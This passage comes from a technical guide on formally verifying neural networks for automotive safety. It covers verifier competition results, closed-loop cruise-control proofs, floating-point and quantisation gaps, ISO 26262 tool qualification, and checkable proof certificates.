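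| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | every pixel, by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 480 s | 36 of 45 (all refuted) |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | not clearly stated | pixels of a 52 × 52 image, amount not stated | about 5 min | 66 of 72 (all proved) |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | from 1 to all 150,528 pixel values, amount not stated | about 20 min | 18 of 18 (all proved) |

α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG16 but none of the road-sign networks' properties, even though VGG16 has about a hundred times as many parameters. VGG16 was easier to verify because a small change to one pixel can push only a few of its neurons across zero. Most of the road-sign properties could not be proved because they are false. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 queries. Many of the road-sign networks' internal signals can only be +1 or -1, so a tiny change can flip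 a signal from one value to the other.

Verifiers have become much faster on networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 results in under 3 seconds, not counting start-up. These appear to be the same queries that took Reluplex 110 hours in total.

None of these image benchmarks comes close to a production camera network. The YOLO detector has a much smaller core than the original YOLOv2, and its property requires only that at least one box still identifies the same object. A colour image of 1280 by 960 pixels has about 3.7 million values, 450 times as many as the 52 by 52 image. The benchmark closest in input size has 1.2 million values, but the tools refuted all six of its queries, so it offers no evidence that they could prove a property at that scale.

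Even a verifier that could handle the full image would prove robustness for only one frame at a time. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, so checking them all at the YOLO benchmark's limit of five minutes each could take 9,000 hours. The next hour of driving would produce new frames to check. The second row of the table suggests that the image generators described earlier are a more practical approach.

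### Does the car stay safe over time?

Verifying y ≤ 2.5 covers only the network's output at a single moment. Suppose a car using the small cruise control is at its chosen gap of 40 m and closing at 20 m/s, so x1 = 0 and x2 = -1. Because y is never negative, the car does not slow down. Unless another system brakes, it hits the vehicle ahead within two seconds, even though y never exceeds 2.5.

Closed-loop verification checks the network together with equations for the car's motion. It starts from a set of possible states, such as a range of gaps and speeds, and repeats two steps:

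1. Enclose every output the network can produce for the current set of states.
2. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the car can reach before the network's next output.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the car is safe for the whole period, provided the equations are right.

This example uses intervals to analyze one round for the small network. Here x1 = 1 stands for 20 m, x2 = 1 stands for 20 m/s, and the network updates its output every 0.1 seconds. The gap starts 0 to 2 m too long and the closing speed starts at 0 to 2 m/s, so x1 lies in [0, 0.1] and x2 in [-0.1, 0]. This puts z1 in [-0.1, 0.1], z2 in [0, 0.2] and y in [0, 0.3]. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the closing speed after 0.1 seconds is at most 2.03 m/s. The true maximum of y is 0.2, so the exact bound is 2.02 m/s. This error is tiny, but it enlarges the starting set for the next round,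 and five seconds of driving take 50 rounds. Better tools limit the growth by expressing each state as a formula in the starting state, or by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four verification tools tried on 12 benchmarks, including an adaptive cruise control. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance and the relative speed. The car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind a vehicle doing 32 to 32.2 m/s, which then brakes at about 2 m/s². For five seconds, the distance to the vehicle ahead must stay above 10 m plus 1.4 seconds times the car's own speed.

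All four tools proved this. CORA took 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and JuliaReach 0.5. immrax took 0.12 seconds, but it modelled the network as reacting continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. Such a change can reverse the result. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved the property with periodic updates, while immrax found a violation with continuous ones.

The cruise control result is weaker than it looks because the test ends before the controller has to brake. At 30.2 m/s, the required distance is about 52 m. A rough calculation with the benchmark's equations shows that a car holding that speed would still be about 67 m behind after five seconds, when the test ends, and would fall below the required distance only after about 6.6 seconds. The proof therefore shows that the network does not speed up enough to use up the margin, but not that it brakes in time. Engineers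 can check whether their own closed-loop scenarios are too easy by replacing the network with one that does nothing and seeing whether the property still holds.

Closed-loop tools also handle only much smaller networks. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the controllers in these benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. No tool has solved a spacecraft docking benchmark with only two layers of 256 neurons, because the spacecraft's speed limit depends non-linearly on distance. The cruise control's network receives exact distances and speeds, so the proof does not cover radar or camera errors.

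### The order of work

Before starting a long proof attempt, it makes sense to try to break the property using test data, random inputs, the corners of the region and an attack program. SuperSimple runs one standard attack, computes linear bounds and stops without splitting. In the 2026 competition, it found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. The proof figure slightly understates what such simple bounds can do, because some benchmark proposers had filtered out the easy proofs. The engineer should rerun any counterexample on the target hardware, since rounding differences can make it disappear.

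If the attack fails, the next step is to compute fast bounds, starting with intervals or zonotopes and then linear bounds. These may already prove the property. If not, the number of neurons they leave unstable helps to predict whether splitting will finish. Twenty unstable neurons give at most about a million cases, and the verifier will usually need to check far fewer. With thousands of unstable neurons, whether splitting finishes depends on how quickly the bounds rule out whole groups of cases.

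The last step is to split on the inputs if there are only a few, and on the neurons otherwise. A few trial runs on smaller regions are worthwhile before a long one. If the running time rises steeply as the regions get wider, as it did in the Reluplex experiments, a longer time limit is unlikely to be enough for the full region.

### What to change after a timeout

The first things to try are more time, a second tool or better settings, because they leave the claim unchanged. The same goes for splitting the region into smaller boxes and verifying each one, as long as the boxes cover the whole region. CROWN-Reach verified a quadrotor benchmark this way, using 1,024 boxes and almost an hour of computing.

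**Region.** Shrinking the region makes the proof easier but leaves the excluded inputs unproved. JuliaReach could prove the same quadrotor property only after reducing the range of each of six starting values to a hundredth of its width. The reduced region has a trillionth of the original volume, too little to support a claim about the original task. In the small cruise control, one pass of linear bounds proves the limit for x1 up to 0.5. The engineer could add code that caps x1 at 0.5 before it reaches the network, so the proof covers every input again. But the car would then close large gaps more slowly, and the cap would become safety-related code with its own requirement and tests.

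Replacing the network with a smaller one, or one with fewer inputs, often makes verification easier. The proof applies only to the new network, and test results from the old one no longer count as evidence for it. If the change is meant to preserve the function exactly, for example by removing neurons that are always off, someone has to prove that the two networks are equivalent over the input region being verified.

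**Training.** Retraining also produces a new network, so the team has to repeat its tests, but it can make verification much faster. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of inputs. The requirement stays the same, but the team has to check whether the new controller still drives well enough.

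A single pass of linear bounds would prove the property if the limit on y were raised from 2.5 to 3, but this would weaken the claim. The higher limit is acceptable only if the hazard analysis shows that a driver can still correct an unwanted acceleration of 3 m/s². Otherwise, the limit has to stay at 2.5, and the property remains unresolved until the team finds a proof or changes the design.

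## Carrying the proof over to the code in the vehicle

The proof that the small cruise control never demands more than 2 m/s² holds for exact real numbers, but ISO 26262 applies to the software in the car, which rounds most results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the implementation gap. The safety case needs a separate argument that the 2 m/s² limit also holds for the software in the car.

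### From the trained model to the chip

Several steps lie between the trained network and the program that runs in the car, and each can change the output:

| Step | What can change |
|---|---|
| Export to an ONNX file | A conversion mistake can alter a layer. The file does not fix the order of additions. |
| Quantisation | Weights and intermediate values move to the nearest step on a coarse scale. |
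| Compilation | The compiler may merge layers or pick another algorithm for the same operation. |
| Inference library | Functions such as the exponential round differently in different libraries. Some libraries replace extremely small values with zero. |
| Chip | Parallel units may add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. |

A conversion mistake or a coarse scale can change the output noticeably. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the export to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. The later steps usually change only the output's last digits. For example, a library can compute a convolution, the basic operation of image networks, with a plain loop, a matrix multiplication or a Fourier transform. These methods are mathematically equivalent but round at different points, and some graphics-card software switches between them automatically.

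### Why the order of a sum matters

A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits. Above 2^24 = 16,777,216, the format can therefore represent only even integers. The sum 2^24 + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rounding rule takes it back to 2^24. So

2^24 + 1 - 2^24 = 0 in single precision,

while double precision, with 53 digits, gives the correct answer, 1. Changing the order also helps: 2^24 - 2^24 + 1 is 1 in both formats.

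The order of addition can change the result even with the small numbers a cruise control uses. In single precision, adding 2^-24 to 1 twice leaves 1 unchanged, whereas adding the two small numbers first gives 1 + 2^-23, a difference of about 0.0000001. A layer with a thousand inputs adds a thousand products per neuron, and later layers can magnify the rounding errors.

### A sound bound that misses the deployed result

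Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the resulting interval always contains the exact result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that this interval may still exclude the result that the car computes.

A sum of three numbers is enough to show that a verifier's bound can be correct for the real-valued network but wrong for the deployed code. Suppose the verifier calculates (1 + 1) + 2^24. Every step is exact in single precision, so its interval contains only the true sum, 16,777,218. If the deployed code starts with 2^24 and adds the ones afterwards, rounding discards each one and the code returns 16,777,216. Some zonotope tools widen their intervals to allow for rounding, but the deployed result still falls outside the widened interval when the sum is 2^24 and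 nine ones.

A verifier could search for the order of the numbers that gives the most extreme result. Sorting them from largest to smallest does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

They also tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. For this they built image classifiers that behave normally under one kind of arithmetic and misbehave under another. Every verifier missed the misbehaviour in at least two of the four test cases. Quite ordinary conditions can affect the arithmetic. With the same library and graphics card, processing ten images at once instead of one changed the order of the sums.

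Ordinary networks are far less exposed than these, which were built to deceive. Murray searched for failures in three normally trained image classifiers that a real-arithmetic tool had certified as robust. An attack program found none at the usual size of image change. Failures appeared for specially chosen images, but only with changes between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, which are far too small to matter in practice. For a network trained in-house, dealing with rounding is therefore mostly a matter of leaving enough margin. If the network comes from an outside supplier, the assessor also has to ask who could have altered the weights.

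### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding can also affect the answer "violated". In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years. They therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10^-6, which also accepted counterexamples that only just failed to break the property.

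The tolerance left the top four places unchanged, but it turned some "proved" answers into errors. The number of answers counted as incorrect rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect answers under either rule.

Some of those extra errors may actually be correct proofs. If the cruise control's limit were 2, the requirement y ≤ 2 would hold for every input. But at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the output is exactly 2, which is within a millionth of a violation, so the tolerant rule would count that point as a counterexample and the correct proof as a mistake.

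Counterexamples seem to rarely disappear when a network is translated into code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, translated competition networks into C and replayed the published counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 violated properties, at least one counterexample still worked. If a counterexample does disappear on the car's processor, the engineer should not record the property as passed, because the output is so close to the limit that a new compiler version could push it over.

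### Leaving a margin for rounding

The simplest remedy is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the requirement sets. For the small cruise control, calculating the margin between the two limits takes only a few lines.

In single precision, each addition has a relative error of at most u = 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8. Multiplying by 1 or -1 is exact, and so is ReLU, which only compares a number with zero. Let h1 and h2 be the exact outputs of the two hidden neurons. The earlier proof gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

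1. The computed values of h1 and h2 are off by at most u·h1 and u·h2, which together is at most 2u.
2. The final addition rounds a number no larger than 2 + 2u, which adds an error of at most 2u + 2u².

The total rounding error is about 4u, or 2.4 × 10^-7. The deployed network's demand therefore stays below 2.0000003 m/s², and the margin of 0.5 is about two million times larger than the error. Even in half precision, where u is 2^-11, the error is only about 0.002. An engineer could use the verifier to prove y ≤ 2.49 and reserve 0.01 for rounding.

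Larger networks need a general formula. For a sum of n products, the error is at most

((1 + u)^n - 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

This holds for any order of additions, which removes the difficulty that Szász and colleagues identified. With a thousand products in single precision, the first factor is about 0.00006. In Murray's analysis, each layer multiplies the error from the previous layer by at most a factor that depends on the weights, then adds new error. The formula assumes that no value overflows (exceeds the largest number the format can hold), so this needs a separate check at every layer.

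The margin has almost no drawback for a small controller. In a deep network, the worst-case errors multiply and can use up the whole margin, even though the real errors are much smaller.

### Fixing the order of operations

If the order of operations in the car is known, the verifier can use the same order. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds then contain the result computed in the car, as long as the verifier also uses the same precision. At each addition, the computed value lies between the same sum rounded down and rounded up, so every value stays within its interval, including the output.

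This is realistic for a small controller compiled from plain C loops that run on a single processor core, but much harder on a graphics chip. PyTorch and Keras have settings that fix the choice of algorithm, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the standard program for running ONNX files has none. The project must also switch off compiler options that allow reordering, and repeat the analysis whenever the compiler or library changes.

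### Certification that accounts for rounding

Murray built rounding into a method for proving local robustness. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the lead of the winning class over a rival can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is m and the input can move by a distance ε, the usual check is m > L·ε. Rounding has no such constant, because it can shift the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Murray therefore adds two separate error terms:

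m > L·ε + E_centre + E_region.

E_centre covers rounding at the original input, where the program measures m, and E_region covers rounding at every other input in the region. The engineer can also tighten the bound by running the network in double precision and measuring the actual size of its errors and internal values.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the method certified as robust in single precision:

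| Network | Rounding ignored | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics, 28 inputs) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

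Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the task. The photographs have 3,072 input values, so the numbers in the sums are large compared with the permitted change. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture.

Each check took a few milliseconds on a laptop. Murray also tested ERAN, an older tool whose DeepPoly analysis can account for rounding. On four of the five image networks, ERAN could still prove only 1.3% to 70% of its results once it accounted for rounding, even though Murray had set it to undercount the rounding errors.

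Neither tool certified a single input in half precision. This is a serious limitation for cars, because low-precision arithmetic is attractive on small processors. The method also does not yet cover accelerators that merge several operations into one, and the experiments used only fully connected classifiers. A theorem prover has checked Murray's mathematics, but not the Python program that applies it.

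### Verifying the quantised network

Quantisation changes a network more than rounding in single precision does. It usually replaces each number v with an 8-bit integer,

clamp(round(v / s)),

where s is the step size and "clamp" cuts off values outside the integer range. Suppose training had given the cruise control two output weights of 1.24 instead of 1. Its true maximum would be 2.48, just inside the limit. With steps of 1/16, both weights become 1.25 and the maximum rises to 2.5, so the whole margin is gone.

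Integer addition is exact as long as nothing overflows, so the order in which terms are added doesn't affect the result. A proof about an integer network therefore carries over to the code in the vehicle more easily than one about a floating-point network.

One approach is to keep the proof for the original network and bound how far the quantised version can differ from it. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, send one zonotope through each network and subtract the results. They treat rounding and clamping as a single operation, which needs only one new noise symbol. If the bound on the difference for the cruise control were 0.1, the quantised demand would be at most 2.1.

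Tests on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks compared the method with the single-pass analysis in an earlier tool, QEBVerif. For the two smallest input regions, zonotopes with added constraints gave bounds about 70 to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's and took 65 to 80% less time. For larger regions, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower. Plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average.

The alternative is to verify the integer network directly, with an SMT solver or integer programming. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that, for linear conditions such as y ≤ 2.5, the problem remains in NP, as it is for real-valued networks. Quantisation therefore does not make verification fundamentally harder in theory, but Debbas and colleagues describe the existing exact methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale. For the small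 cruise control with 8-bit inputs, exhaustive testing on the car's processor is still the better choice.

### Verifying the C code

A proof about the C code would cover the number format and the order of operations as written. General-purpose software verifiers can in principle provide one, because they model each variable bit by bit. They can find faults that do not exist in real arithmetic. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never falls as x rises in real arithmetic, but in single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003. For this reason, a proof in real arithmetic that braking never decreases as an obstacle gets closer could fail to hold in the car.

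Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 C programs with known correct answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no definite answer for the rest, so roughly one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying the code of the mathematical functions hardly helped. Most of the versions tested were from 2024, and some tools have improved since, but an assessor could not accept a verdict from such a tool without further evidence.

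### Run-time errors are a separate question

Car manufacturers and their suppliers already use abstract interpretation on C code, for a different purpose. Analysers such as Astrée prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as overflows, divisions by zero, out-of-bounds array accesses or invalid pointers. They also find data races, in which two tasks access the same variable without coordination and at least one changes it. Astrée takes floating-point rounding into account.

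Such a proof rules out these failures but doesn't show that the program's output is right. For example, the altered cruise control with the third neuron breaks its limit, yet its code can be free of run-time errors. Astrée can also check a condition such as y ≤ 2.5 if the engineer writes it into the code. But its general-purpose domains are not designed for networks, and intervals alone would give an upper bound of 4 and raise a false alarm.

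The two kinds of proof complement each other, because proofs about the network's output usually assume that nothing overflows. Suppose the quantised cruise control stores z1 in a signed 8-bit integer with steps of 1/64. The largest value it can hold is 127/64, or about 1.98. At x1 = x2 = 1, z1 is 2, which needs the integer 128. If the code does not clamp this value, it typically wraps round to -128, which represents -2. ReLU then turns -2 into 0, and the demand drops from 2 to 0. An overflow analysis would reveal this fault, but checking the limit of 2.5 alone would not, because the limit still holds.

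This kind of analysis works on whole control units. In *Finding all Potential Run-Time Errors and Data Races in Automotive Software*, Kästner, Miné and colleagues (2017) ran Astrée on early development versions of two controllers, both with known faults. For a truck's brake controller with about 178,000 lines of C, the analysis took 56 minutes and reported 776 places with possible errors. It also reported four data races, all of which were real. For a tank controller with 2.85 million lines, it took more than 16 hours and reported about 1,200 places with possible errors. These were first runs without tuning. Only a run with no alarms proves that the errors are absent, so engineers have to fix or explain every alarm.

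### Comparing the model with the target

None of these proofs shows that the engineers exported the right network. A back-to-back test can catch export mistakes by running the original model and the compiled code on the car's processor with the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

If the export swaps the cruise control's two inputs, the largest possible demand is still 2, so every proof of the limit still succeeds. But at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the model gives 2 and the swapped version gives 1, so a single test at that input reveals the mistake.

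The rounding calculation also gives a pass mark for the test. In single precision, the two outputs should differ by no more than about 2.4 × 10^-7 if the model runs in exact arithmetic, or twice that if it also runs in single precision. A larger difference means something other than rounding has changed. For quantised code, the bound from a method like that of Debbas and colleagues can serve as the pass mark. Good test inputs include the corners of the region, points where a neuron's sum is close to zero, and any counterexamples from earlier versions.

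Cordeiro and colleagues consider automated testing currently more effective than software verifiers for neural network code, although testing cannot prove correctness. The team has to test the exact program that will go into the car, built with the same compiler settings, and repeat the tests after every change to the network, compiler, library or chip.

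## Justifying trust in the verifier

An assessor can check the three-case proof for the small cruise control by hand. For a network with a few hundred neurons, a proof may run to thousands of cases, and the assessor sees only the result "proved" from a verifier that may contain bugs. ISO 26262 covers this problem in Part 8, clause 11, on confidence in the use of software tools.

### How the standard classifies a tool

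The team first asks what a fault in the tool could do. The tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction can neither introduce an error into the vehicle's software nor keep the team from finding one. Otherwise it is TI2, which applies to most tools according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*. The team then rates how likely it is to prevent or notice a wrong output. In Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools*, tool error detection is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for everything else. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

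| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 require it. The numbers are easy to misread. TCL1 stands for high confidence and TCL3 for low, as Siemens explains, but Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 26262* (2015) has the scale backwards. The same article gives a clear account of the four qualification methods:

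- Increased confidence from use relies on a record of success in similar projects.
- Evaluation of the development process looks at how carefully the tool's makers work.
- Validation puts the tool itself through demanding tests.
- Development in accordance with a safety standard means that the makers followed a standard such as ISO 26262 when they built the tool.

For the higher ASILs, the standard highly recommends the last two. A qualified TCL3 tool is acceptable, and Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* calls it a common misconception that every tool must be TCL1.

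### One verifier at different levels

The level depends on how a project uses the tool, so the same verifier can end up anywhere from TCL1 to TCL3. Here is a plausible classification for the cruise control's limit of 2.5 m/s², though an assessor could disagree with some of the ratings:

| Use of the answer "proved" | Impact | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces all tests of the limit | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
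| The team also tests the limit at many inputs | TI2 | TD3 or TD2 | TCL3 or TCL2 |
| A second, unrelated verifier has to agree | TI2 | TD2 or TD1 | TCL2 or TCL1 |
| A separate program checks every step of the proof | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |

If the proof replaces the tests, a false "proved" result leaves a violation in the car that nobody is looking for. Keeping the tests helps catch gross errors, but not violations confined to a tiny part of the input box. Suppose the network had an extra term, 1000·ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1.999). The demand would reach 3 at x1 = x2 = 1, but it would exceed 2.5 in only about one 30-millionth of the box, so a million random tests would probably miss the violation.

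With a proof checker, the verifier drops to TCL1, but the checker needs its own classification because a bug in it could let a false proof through. The checker can, however, be a much smaller program than the verifier.

A team could also run its full set of tests without relying on the proof. That might justify TI1, but the proof would then add nothing to the safety case.

Validation is probably the most realistic of the four qualification methods for a verifier that came out of research. A record of use is hard to build when the tools change every year. Competition results don't quite provide one, because the α,β-CROWN team asks people to use the tool's main version for anything except reproducing those results. Evaluating the development process would be awkward for Vibecheck, because an AI assistant wrote its code in two months. If a supplier says that an independent agency has qualified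 its verifier, the engineer should ask which version, use and layer types the certificate covers.

### Benchmarks with known answers

In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No tool found a counterexample, so nothing contradicted these results, but they later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, where nobody knows the right answers to the hardest queries.

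Something similar may have happened in 2026, when a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries and α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT received a full score because no tool found a counterexample. Its proofs may well be correct, but we can't tell from the score.

The SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this problem by building each network from a 3-SAT formula, using a construction much like the one in the earlier argument that verification is NP-complete. Of its 100 formulas, 50 are known to be satisfiable and 50 are known to be unsatisfiable, so a verifier should find exactly 50 violations. All the networks have a single hidden layer, so the benchmark tests only a small part of a verifier's code.

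Zhou and colleagues instead trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. These aims conflict because training against one attack tends to undo the defence against earlier ones, so they reused the last 300 attacks on each example during training. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that these also missed. They also mixed in ordinary queries so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

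Three of the four verifiers they tested gave false proofs:

- On two networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" all ten false properties when they split on neurons. When they split on inputs, they "proved" seven and four.
- Marabou's 2023 version "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on three networks, one with the activation function tanh and two vision transformers.
- PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version gave no false proofs, but neither could run the transformers.

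No tool gave a false proof for a fully connected ReLU network, the kind that a cruise control is likely to use.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both relied on a library called auto_LiRPA. An average pooling layer slides a window over its inputs and outputs the mean in each position. The library assumed that the windows never overlap, and when they did, it computed wrong bounds without a warning. Take the inputs 0, 1, 1, 0 and a window of two. Without overlap the means are 0.5 and 0.5, but if the window moves one step at a time they are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. A bound calculated for the first layout can easily be too low for the second. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its authors suspect the connection to the commercial optimiser Gurobi.

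Coding mistakes are not the only danger, since researchers have also shown that numerical errors inside a solver can produce false proofs.

### Wrong answers in the competitions

In the 2025 competition, a tolerance of 10^-6 for counterexamples raised the number of incorrect results from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. The detailed results from Kaulen and colleagues show that the entire increase came from SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to all 50 of that year's queries. A proof and a counterexample for the same query can't both be right, yet without the tolerance all three tools earned points for these answers. The proofs are probably false, given that the benchmark is designed to hide violations, but some doubt remains because the counterexamples counted against them only once the organisers allowed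 a tolerance.

For 2026, the organisers changed the rule. A counterexample now refutes another tool's proof only if it breaks the property exactly in one fixed software environment. If it falls short by up to 10^-4, it still earns points but does not count against anyone else. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the two benchmarks:

| Tool | SoundnessBench (60): proved / refuted / incorrect | SAT ReLU (100): proved / refuted / incorrect |
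|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 / 45 / 1 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 / 39 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 / 7 / 0 | 39 / 50 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 / 13 / 8 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| CORA | 14 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 49 / 1 |
| SuperSimple | 11 / 0 / 0 | 31 / 34 / 14 |

Across the whole main track, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, and PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. These figures also include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. The sentence-classification benchmark accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94. Both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, which had no incorrect results on that benchmark in 2025. The new check on counterexamples may therefore explain many of the 86, unless the tool changed and the listed version number was not updated.

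A project can write its own tests with known answers, using the layers and number ranges of its own network. The small cruise control example has a true maximum of 2, so a complete verifier must refute a limit of 1.99 and prove one of 2.01. It should also find the narrow violation caused by the extra term above. The project can also run the network at sample inputs and check that each neuron's value lies within the bounds the verifier computed. This takes little compute, and ACT does it automatically. The check could have exposed the pooling bug, but it doesn't catch everything, and ACT still had ten incorrect results in 2026.

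### Proofs that a small program can check

Tests can only show that a verifier was right on the test cases, but a proof certificate lets someone check the actual result used in the safety case. The certificate sets out the proof that there is no violation, using steps simple enough for a small program to check.

Take the case of the cruise control in which z1 and z2 are both at least 0. A violation would have to satisfy three constraints:

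y - 2·x1 = 0
x1 ≤ 1
-y < -2.5

The last line is y > 2.5 with the signs reversed. If we multiply the second line by 2, leave the others unchanged, and add them all up, the variables on the left cancel and the right side is 0 + 2 - 2.5 = -0.5. The result is 0 < -0.5, which is false, so no input can satisfy all three constraints.

The certificate for this case consists of the multipliers 1, 2 and 1. A result called Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. Finding them can take a lot of work, but checking them takes one multiplication per constraint and a sum. The full proof needs one such calculation for each of the three cases:

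| Case | What the case says about y | Limits to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | y ≤ 0.5·x1 - 0.5·x2 + 1 | 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 0.5 × (-x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | y = 2·x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole box, which they do because each split covers both signs of a neuron's sum. In the first case, it must confirm that the sloped line lies above the ReLU for every z2 between -2 and 2. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found its multipliers.

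Errors in the search therefore do little harm. If a bug had produced the multiplier 3 instead of 2 in the last case, the sum would give only x1 < 0.5, which is not a contradiction, so the checker would reject the proof. A tiny rounding error may still leave the proof valid. If the multiplier were 1.9999999 instead of 2, the sum would give x1 > 5,000,001, which still contradicts x1 ≤ 1. The checker needs exact arithmetic, or careful rounding, for its own sums.

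The checker should also read the network and the property from the original files. If it used the verifier's translation of the network, a mistake like the one with the pooling windows could go unnoticed. Even a correct proof covers only the arithmetic it describes, so rounding on the car's hardware must be justified separately.

### Which verifiers can produce proofs

Marabou records its proof as a tree, with a branch for each side of a split and multipliers at the end of each branch. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes how this led to the first formally verified checker for neural network proofs, meaning one whose developers proved it correct. The same paper describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible. Cordeiro and colleagues mention that Marabou also has a built-in checker, which is convenient for routine use. However, a checker outside the tool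 gives an assessor better grounds for confidence because it need not share any code with the verifier.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with producing proofs. The records take up a lot of memory, since their size depends on the number of splits, and the verifier has to switch off optimisations that the proof format does not support. Many of the records also turn out to be unnecessary. In the last case above, for instance, the proof never uses the limits on x2. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that removes unused steps. It made proofs 37 to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88%. The verifier still has to store the unused steps during the search, because they can only be identified afterwards.

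Elboher and colleagues propose to shrink the network first. CORA can merge neurons with similar ranges and replace their contribution to the next layer with an interval. Suppose the cruise control had a hundred more neurons that together always add between 0 and 0.3 to y. The smaller network would have only the original two, plus an unknown number between 0 and 0.3. The certificate then has two parts:

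1. Marabou proves that y ≤ 2.5 holds for the smaller network, whatever the unknown number is. Here the maximum is 2.3.
2. A separate proof shows that the smaller network's possible outputs always include the original network's output. This takes only interval arithmetic, layer by layer.

If the smaller network is too coarse to prove the property, the method adds neurons back and tries again. Elboher and colleagues had not yet implemented the full method when they published it in June 2025, so the expected savings were untested.

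NeuralSAT's developers have also published work on generating and checking proofs. The competition does not yet require certificates, though Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both call this a long-term goal. Until it does, the highest-scoring tools may not be the ones whose results are easiest to check.

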